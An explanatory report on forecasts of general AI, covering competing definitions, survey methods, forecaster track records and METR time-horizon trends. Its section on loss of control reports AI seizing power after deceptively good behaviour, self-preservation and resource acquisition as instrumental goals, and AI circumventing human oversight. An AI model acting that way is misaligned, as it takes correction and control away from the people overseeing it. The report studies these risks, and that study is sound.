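# When AI could reach general intelligence, and how to plan if benefits come before loss of control

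## What do general intelligence, loss of control and sentience mean here?

Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring a period of fast, welcome benefits before humans lose control of it. The gap is the time between the first broad benefits and loss of control, if that happens. Anyone planning for the gap needs to know what marks its start and end, but forecasters use the same few words for different events.

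As of December 2026, companies sell AI agents, programs that can operate a user's browser or whole computer and work through a task on their own. Agents are still unreliable at times, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a May 2026 finding by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that a model from the AI company Anthropic could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with 80% success. Stronger models have come out since. AI also speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with AI responsible for perhaps 80%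 of the acceleration.

### Five tests for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. This definition is too loose to determine when AGI has arrived, so forecasters write their own tests.

Two of the best-known tests come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others for the full automation of labour. Both groups were told to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so the machines need not be in use anywhere.

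The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and forecasters with strong records, about another test. The remaining two, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), are milestones in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first milestone in that model is an Automated Coder, which could replace an AI project's entire coding staff.

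| Test | Whom the AI must beat | At what work | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Unaided, and cheaper than the workers |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than the workers |
| LEAP's AGI | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
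| SAR | The world's best human researchers, working without AI | AI research | A company would choose the AI alone over those researchers |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated |

Suppose a system in a data centre does AI research better than any human, from picking experiments to writing code and interpreting results, and its owner would not trade it for any human team. It passes SAR. But it gives poor tax advice and reads X-rays worse than an ordinary radiologist, so it fails both TED-AI and LEAP's test. Suppose the next version outdoes the top experts in tax, radiology and every other kind of desk work, but costs eight times as much as the people it could replace. It passes TED-AI but fails LEAP's test, solely because of its price. If the price drops far enough, it passes LEAP's test too. It still cannot wire a new house, so on a literal reading it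 falls short of HLMI and of the full automation of labour.

The tests also can't be ranked neatly by difficulty. A cheap system that outperformed 90% of professionals at desk work, but never the best of them, would meet LEAP's standard but not the TED-AI standard.

Survey dates can depend on wording even when the questions seem to describe the same event. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the surveyed researchers' 50% date for full automation of labour was about 70 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, which may have made full automation look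 harder. Some respondents may also have counted physical work or actual adoption for one question but not the other. Gaps of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the difference is probably not a fluke of one sample, and it is a good reason to distrust any survey date quoted without its question.

LEAP panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system itself appears. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up gives a stricter wording, much closer to TED-AI, under which a commercial system must exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

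SAR is the narrowest of the five tests but may be the most consequential, because it bears directly on recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that makes better AI, and the better AI then does that research faster. A company with SAR might move on quickly to TED-AI and then to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project roughly defines "much better" as a gap twice as large as the one between the best humans and the median professional. The pace of these steps is uncertain. In the group's simulations, going from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

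### Losing control, suddenly or gradually

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Some definitions of loss of control are broader. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed definitions from research, law and other safety-critical industries and found no agreement. A bill before the US Senate would cover an AI that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, under a definition that broad, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. The playbook proposes three degrees, based on how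 severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. A deviation would not end the period of benefits before loss of control. But extinction is too narrow a test for the end of that period, since people could lose the power to correct AI systems and go on living.

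In the sudden form, AI systems seize power abruptly, perhaps after a period of deceptively good behaviour. The worry arises because training does not guarantee alignment, which means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

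A harmless error of that sort is more worrying when combined with instrumental goals, which are pursued because they help achieve another goal, such as staying switched on to finish a task. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers' page on their survey of researchers, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources because both help with whatever task it has. Of the 1,322 researchers who gave an opinion, 54% thought the problem it describes was very important or among the most important in the field. This figure doesn't show whether the argument is correct.

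People could also lose control gradually, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI takes over the work, that income stops flowing mainly to workers, and they have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that keep humans in charge. People might notice and try to stop this, but the firms that benefit can spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion.

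Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure a decline already under way. Their argument also assumes that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence, a premise that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in its critique of such scenarios. A serious crisis partway through could change the outcome. A slow process can also end abruptly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an accumulative kind of loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some event triggers the loss.

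The speed of a loss of control is separate from its cause. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors. Sudden loss is usually active and gradual loss usually passive, though a government in a crisis could delegate many important decisions to AI within a week. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) links control to setting and achieving goals, and on that view AI far below superintelligence can already take away some human control.

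The gap between benefits and loss of control would be very different if the loss were sudden than if it were gradual. A sudden loss would happen at a roughly identifiable time, while a gradual one could begin while the benefits are still growing. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people keep their wealth and the economy booms, and this prosperity hides the fact that they no longer control the economy.

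### What a timeline counts down to

A timeline is a forecast, best given as a probability distribution, of when a stated AI milestone will be reached. The milestone often goes unstated in conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may have in mind:

- the development of an AI system with particular capabilities;
- some effect in the physical world;
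- the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out;
- AI taking over AI research, with humans in practice out of the loop;
- visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge;
- the death of every human being.

A forecaster who expects SAR within two years and another who expects no visible effect on economic growth for ten years could both be right, because the first is timing a capability inside a laboratory and the second is timing its effects outside. Lifland and colleagues think SAR will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, while LEAP's median expert puts AGI at 2050, assuming it comes this century. Different definitions explain some of that gap, since SAR concerns one profession and LEAP's test adds a price limit and a vote. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Lifland and colleagues also put the chance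 of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, and TED-AI would meet most of LEAP's criteria.

The list also shows that the gap has more than one possible end. The point of no return could pass while services are still improving and nobody is yet aware of a takeover. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no single moment of decision, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point. If he is right, the time to act will run out while life still seems good.

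### Intelligence, autonomy, consciousness and sentience

It is easy to assume that a machine clever enough to outwit people must also have wishes and feelings. Everyday cases suggest otherwise.

Intelligence here means competence at tasks. A phone chess app can beat a grandmaster, but it does nothing until someone opens it, and few people think it feels pain when it loses. Autonomy means carrying out long sequences of actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. A robotic lawn mower, an example from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, has plenty of autonomy but very little intelligence.

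Consciousness is the capacity for any experience, and sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A newborn baby is sentient because it feels hunger and comfort, even though it cannot add two numbers or carry out a plan. A being would be conscious but not sentient if all its experiences were neutral, as looking at a blank grey wall is for most people. No familiar animal clearly fits this description.

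Researchers assess the risk of losing control mostly by looking at a system's intelligence, autonomy and generality, which is the breadth of what it can do. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have high autonomy and high intelligence, yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because it could only drive. Systems that combine all three properties are the hardest to align or control. The assessment does not depend on whether a system has feelings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious or sentient. "Deception", for instance, means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the system intends to deceive.

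## When do forecasters expect general intelligence, and how good is their record?

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of general intelligence range from 2027 to about 2050, and answers to a 2023 survey question gave a date of 2116. The dates differ partly because the forecasts use different milestones, but also because of who was asked and how the questions were asked.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters and treats none of their forecasts as especially reliable. Leaders of AI companies see new systems first, but they also need to raise money. AI researchers know the technology, though few have practised forecasting. Superforecasters have excellent records on political and economic questions but usually know less about AI. The review also covers Metaculus, a website that pools predictions and has nearly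 2,000 responses on AGI.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment). *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports a new date from Sentinel, a forecasting group.

| Respondents | When | Milestone | 50% date | Spread |
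|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,714 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| 774 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| AI company leaders (80,000 Hours) | January 2025 | AGI, without a clear definition | 2 to 5 years away | 25% by 2026, as the review reads their statements |
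| Metaculus forecasters (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that could fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 | Middle half of answers 2031–2036, full range 2027–2045 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
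| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) | |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | About 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
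| Sentinel (Croxton) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Its previous date was 2031 |

LEAP's dates look earlier than they are. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the date of 2050 applies only if they do. Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and by 2065 it is about 60%. That puts the ordinary 50% date in the late 2050s. (This is a rough sum, because the probability and the dates are medians of separate answers.)

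The panel's answers are also half a year older than the AI Futures Project's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's next wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, dealt with major risks, and a wave on benefits was to follow. The May dates therefore come from before METR estimated that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic.

The spreads also measure different things. LEAP's 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is, while the safety leaders' 2031–2036 shows how far apart 59 people's best guesses are. People can give similar best guesses even when each of them is very unsure. One reader of the safety leaders' survey illustrated this with January 2026 figures for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by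 2195.

### How a survey turns answers into a date

The 2047 date comes from about 5,000 numbers, three from each of the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues combined these numbers into a single curve in two steps.

Grace and colleagues first turned each person's answers into a full forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. Every respondent had given three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 8 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60, and the curve fills in the other years. It gives a wait of x years a probability density proportional to x^(k−1) · e^(−x/θ), where k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. With three answers and only two adjustable numbers, the fitted curve usually passes near the answers without hitting all of them. The total probability under a gamma curve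 also always reaches 100% eventually, so a researcher who thinks HLMI might never arrive is counted as expecting a very long wait.

They then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year, and that mean reaches 50% in 2047. This can give a very different answer from averaging people's dates. Suppose two researchers use the simplest gamma curve, in which the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens. One puts the 50% date 10 years away and the other puts it 100 years away, so the average of their dates is 55 years away. But their average probability reaches 50% after only 26 years, when the first is 84% sure that HLMI has arrived and the second is 16% sure. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement calls like this one.

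The form of the question can matter even more. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. They put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, or about 2040. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. They put a 50% chance 34 years away, or about 2057. Fixed periods also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines both halves' answers, and it is hard to say which half came closer to what researchers believe.

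A large sample does not fix any of this. The 2023 curve has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, which Grace and colleagues attribute only to the larger number of respondents, 2,778 compared with 738. They know the average opinion more precisely, but individual researchers disagree as widely as before.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The most likely cause of the 69-year difference is the series of questions that came before the one on full automation. Respondents first estimated when four specific occupations would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just answered 2100 for that job can hardly answer 2050 for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question weren't asked to do this, and many may have pictured a generally brilliant machine without thinking about the hardest task it would face.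 This explanation is a guess, because Grace and colleagues changed both the wording and the preceding questions at the same time.

80,000 Hours offers two other explanations. Respondents may have imagined people continuing to work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines are better at every task. The survey told them to ignore work where being human is an advantage, but they may not have followed the instruction. Respondents may also not have thought very hard about the questions.

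Researchers' estimates of progress in their own areas give some reason to take 2047 more seriously than 2116. Grace and colleagues also asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. If each area keeps moving at the same rate, the median area will reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. This is weak evidence, because the rate may change and some areas will take much longer than the median.

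Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out, the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Yet forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code, moved earlier by only one year on average. The year's news changed the distant forecasts far more than the near-term ones, which suggests that researchers have little confidence in their distant dates.

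### How the choice of respondents changes the date

The safety leaders' question closely resembles the researchers' question on full automation of labour, but it covers over 90% of roles rather than all of them. The safety leaders' median was 2033, and the researchers' 50% date was 2116.

Readers of the survey disagreed about the cause. One thought that replacing "all" with a more practical 90% had removed most of the uncertainty. Another thought the main reason was that the two surveys covered different people. Both probably contributed. The last few jobs could take decades longer than the rest, so dropping them should bring the date forward a lot. But even the safety leaders' question includes a good deal of physical work, and one respondent said restricting it to computer jobs would bring the date forward by only one to three years.

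Selection bias is certainly a problem with this group. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to build a career on preventing AI disasters, and is unlikely to attend such a meeting. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular school of thought, sent them memos by its central figures, and then polled them. The organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one school but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many guests had considered these questions long before. Neither disputed that the survey leaves out much of the wider field.

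Surveying researchers in general reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to go into AI research. Opinion also varies within the field. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, a difference that has appeared in all three surveys. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This could be because company researchers know more about the latest systems or because people who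 believe in fast progress prefer to work at the companies, but the interviews don't show which.

Even among superforecasters, those who follow AI more closely expect AGI sooner. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. In 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members had spent much more time on AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts probably explains some of the change. But 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members were also selected partly for their interest in AI, and that Metaculus users in effect select themselves in the same way.

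LEAP's mixed panel looks like the best protection against selection bias, because it includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and proven forecasters. Its experts and superforecasters gave dates within three years of each other, which is mildly reassuring. However, LEAP's AGI question is about what the panel will agree on, and answers to such questions are easy to misread. A summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader who checked the full report objected that this misreported the answers, because expecting 23% of a panel to choose a scenario is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance.

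### The AI Futures Project's dates, 2025 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might overtake humans within a few years. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but many people took the title as a firm prediction. Their median estimates were later than 2027, which is possible because the forecast has a long tail. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, even if AGI will probably come later.

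Because of this confusion, several newspapers overstated the delay in the group's forecasts when it published new medians in the winter of 2025–26. They compared the new medians with the year the group had earlier called most likely. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects the comparison and lists earlier medians for Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors. The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

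| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland cited corrections to the group's model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*, and early results from a new model influenced Lifland |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model was complete |
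| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | AI coding improved faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Better evidence and modelling |
| November 2026 | About 2028 | About 2028 | METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research |

The April 2026 dates are the January dates moved by the shift the group reported, about a year and a half. The November dates are approximate because Lifland and colleagues gave a range across all the authors, 35–65% before 2028.

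In 2025, the forecast dates moved later, mostly because the forecasters changed their methods. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. Less than a year later, the forecasters moved the dates earlier again because of evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

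Judgement also played a large part in the change of direction in April. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon that AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Another forecaster could have seen the same model and kept the requirement at three years. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. At that rate, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

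In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's forecast conditional on AI development going as fast as the technology permits. The forecasters had never been clear about whether they were allowing for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some had been assuming that nobody would. A small part of the later shift may therefore reflect this new condition.

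The group admits that the November evidence surprised it. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied at below 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the new dates move in the right direction but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 when it is only a possibility. He also thinks that anyone who took the AI companies' reports seriously should have revised their dates months sooner.

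These forecasts can be useful even though they have moved. Kokotajlo's range for superintelligence in January 2026 covered more than 150 years, so a three-year shift in his median was small compared with the uncertainty he had already stated. Good forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the change, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. The older record looks worse by this standard. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, as both spent years catching up with events. Since then their dates have moved in both directions, which is a better sign, but the changes have been large. In January 2026 Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035. By November, every author gave at least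 a 35% chance that it would arrive before 2028. Anyone who relies on one of these medians should expect it to change by several years within a year.

### The record over the past 18 months

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he checked how that article and others' forecasts had held up. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

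| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
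| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most. He gives two reasons for missing so badly. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something more like 10% to 12%.

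The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, another round of the AI Impacts survey, with over 1,000 researchers, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP's experts were closer in 2025, although they disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance of such a result by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

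LEAP's forecasts for time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete, were soon out of date. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median forecasts for the best model by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR listed a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. This was above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly five to nine.

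The panel's forecast for longer tasks has the same weakness. The median expert expected a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Mythos's time horizon was already less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was using in April, models would reach eight hours in less than six months, so the experts were in effect predicting that progress would soon slow sharply.

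Todd's comparison has limits as evidence. Most of the misses he reports have a common cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are closer to one large mistake than to several independent ones. If the trend had faded, the same forecasters would have looked accurate on almost every question. Most of them also correctly expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, which Todd mentions more briefly. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

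Forecasters did better in another comparison. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also nearly right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on software engineering. Their clear misses were again underestimates. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. The only serious miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

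Over a longer period, researchers have been wrong in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 2016 survey of 352 researchers and concluded that their forecasts for 32 milestones were "just right" overall. Later researchers were not always better informed. The 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. In 2022, researchers thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027. 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023.

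*AI 2027* has held up surprisingly well for such a detailed scenario. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, assessing its own work, estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. There were some clear misses. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. It also predicted more growth in public attention to AI than the group's chosen survey measure shows.

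### From short-run accuracy to long-run dates

Recent misses are a good reason to give less weight to confident late dates, especially those from the groups that missed by the most. If a panel expected AI progress to slow and it didn't, the panel's date for AGI is probably too late as well, though we can't tell from the record by how much.

A short-run benchmark forecast depends mainly on whether a trend will continue for another year. A forecast of when AGI will arrive also depends on whether the trend lasts much longer, how well benchmarks reflect real work, and how much AI speeds up its own development. Forecasters who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special skill at judging these other factors. Small errors also grow with time, so someone who slightly misjudges the rate of acceleration can make a decent forecast for next year and still be many years off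 on AGI.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. Yet participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% at each end. The groups' similar scores on near-term questions don't help in choosing between their views of the distant future.

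Applying the company leaders' recent record to their AGI dates would be just as careless. Products they promised within six months took up to three times as long. Stretching their January 2025 forecast of two to five years by up to the same factor gives a range of 2027 to 2040, which includes the medians of Metaculus and the safety leaders. But those products were already in development, and nobody knows whether the same factor applies to a system no one has built.

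No forecaster has a long-run record on AGI, because none of the long-run dates has arrived. People can soon check one forecast from the AI Futures Project. The group considered it likely that, without a deliberate slowdown in development, a company would have an AI it would choose over the world's best researchers by the end of 2027. LEAP's date of 2050 will take much longer to test, but its forecast of eight-hour tasks by 2030 will be an earlier sign of whether the panel is still underestimating progress.

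## Is AI capability growing exponentially?

AI capability is growing roughly exponentially on software tasks whose results a computer can check. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling since 2019, and the latest estimate is one doubling every 3.6 months. It is much harder to say whether AI capability as a whole is growing exponentially, because nobody has found a scale that measures it.

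A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant, whether the growth is fast or slow. If it starts at H and doubles every d months, it reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Savings at 1% annual interest grow exponentially even though they take about 70 years to double. If a car gains 20 km/h every second, its speed rises quickly but not exponentially, because it increases by the same amount each second instead of multiplying. On a chart whose vertical axis goes up in multiples (1, 10, 100), exponential growth is a straight line. The line bends upwards if the doubling time gets shorter and flattens if it gets longer.

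### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence is METR's series of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because models quickly reach the top of ordinary benchmarks, and because those benchmarks can't compare systems as far apart as GPT-2 and the much later o1. The method has four steps.

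1. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks. The original 170 tasks took from one second to about 30 hours. A very short one asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In a task of about an hour, the person writes a program that converts data from one format to another, and in an eight-hour task they make a trading simulator run 30 times faster. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. It averages the times of the people who succeeded, and estimates a length for tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions.
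2. METR runs each AI model on the same tasks, around eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program scores the results.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The curve can be written as P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
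4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the formula this happens when t equals h, so h is the time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour would have an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes. The curve fitted to its success rates would also give it a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task.

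A time horizon of one hour refers to tasks that take people an hour, and models usually finish them much faster. An employer can't necessarily hand a model with that time horizon every task shorter than an hour. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, pointed out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure time horizons at 99% success, because that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

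### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set to 228 tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

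These figures fit together fairly well. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, and five doublings in 20 months is one every four months. That is a little slower than 3.6 months but nowhere near seven. (The check is rough because METR changed the tasks along the way.)

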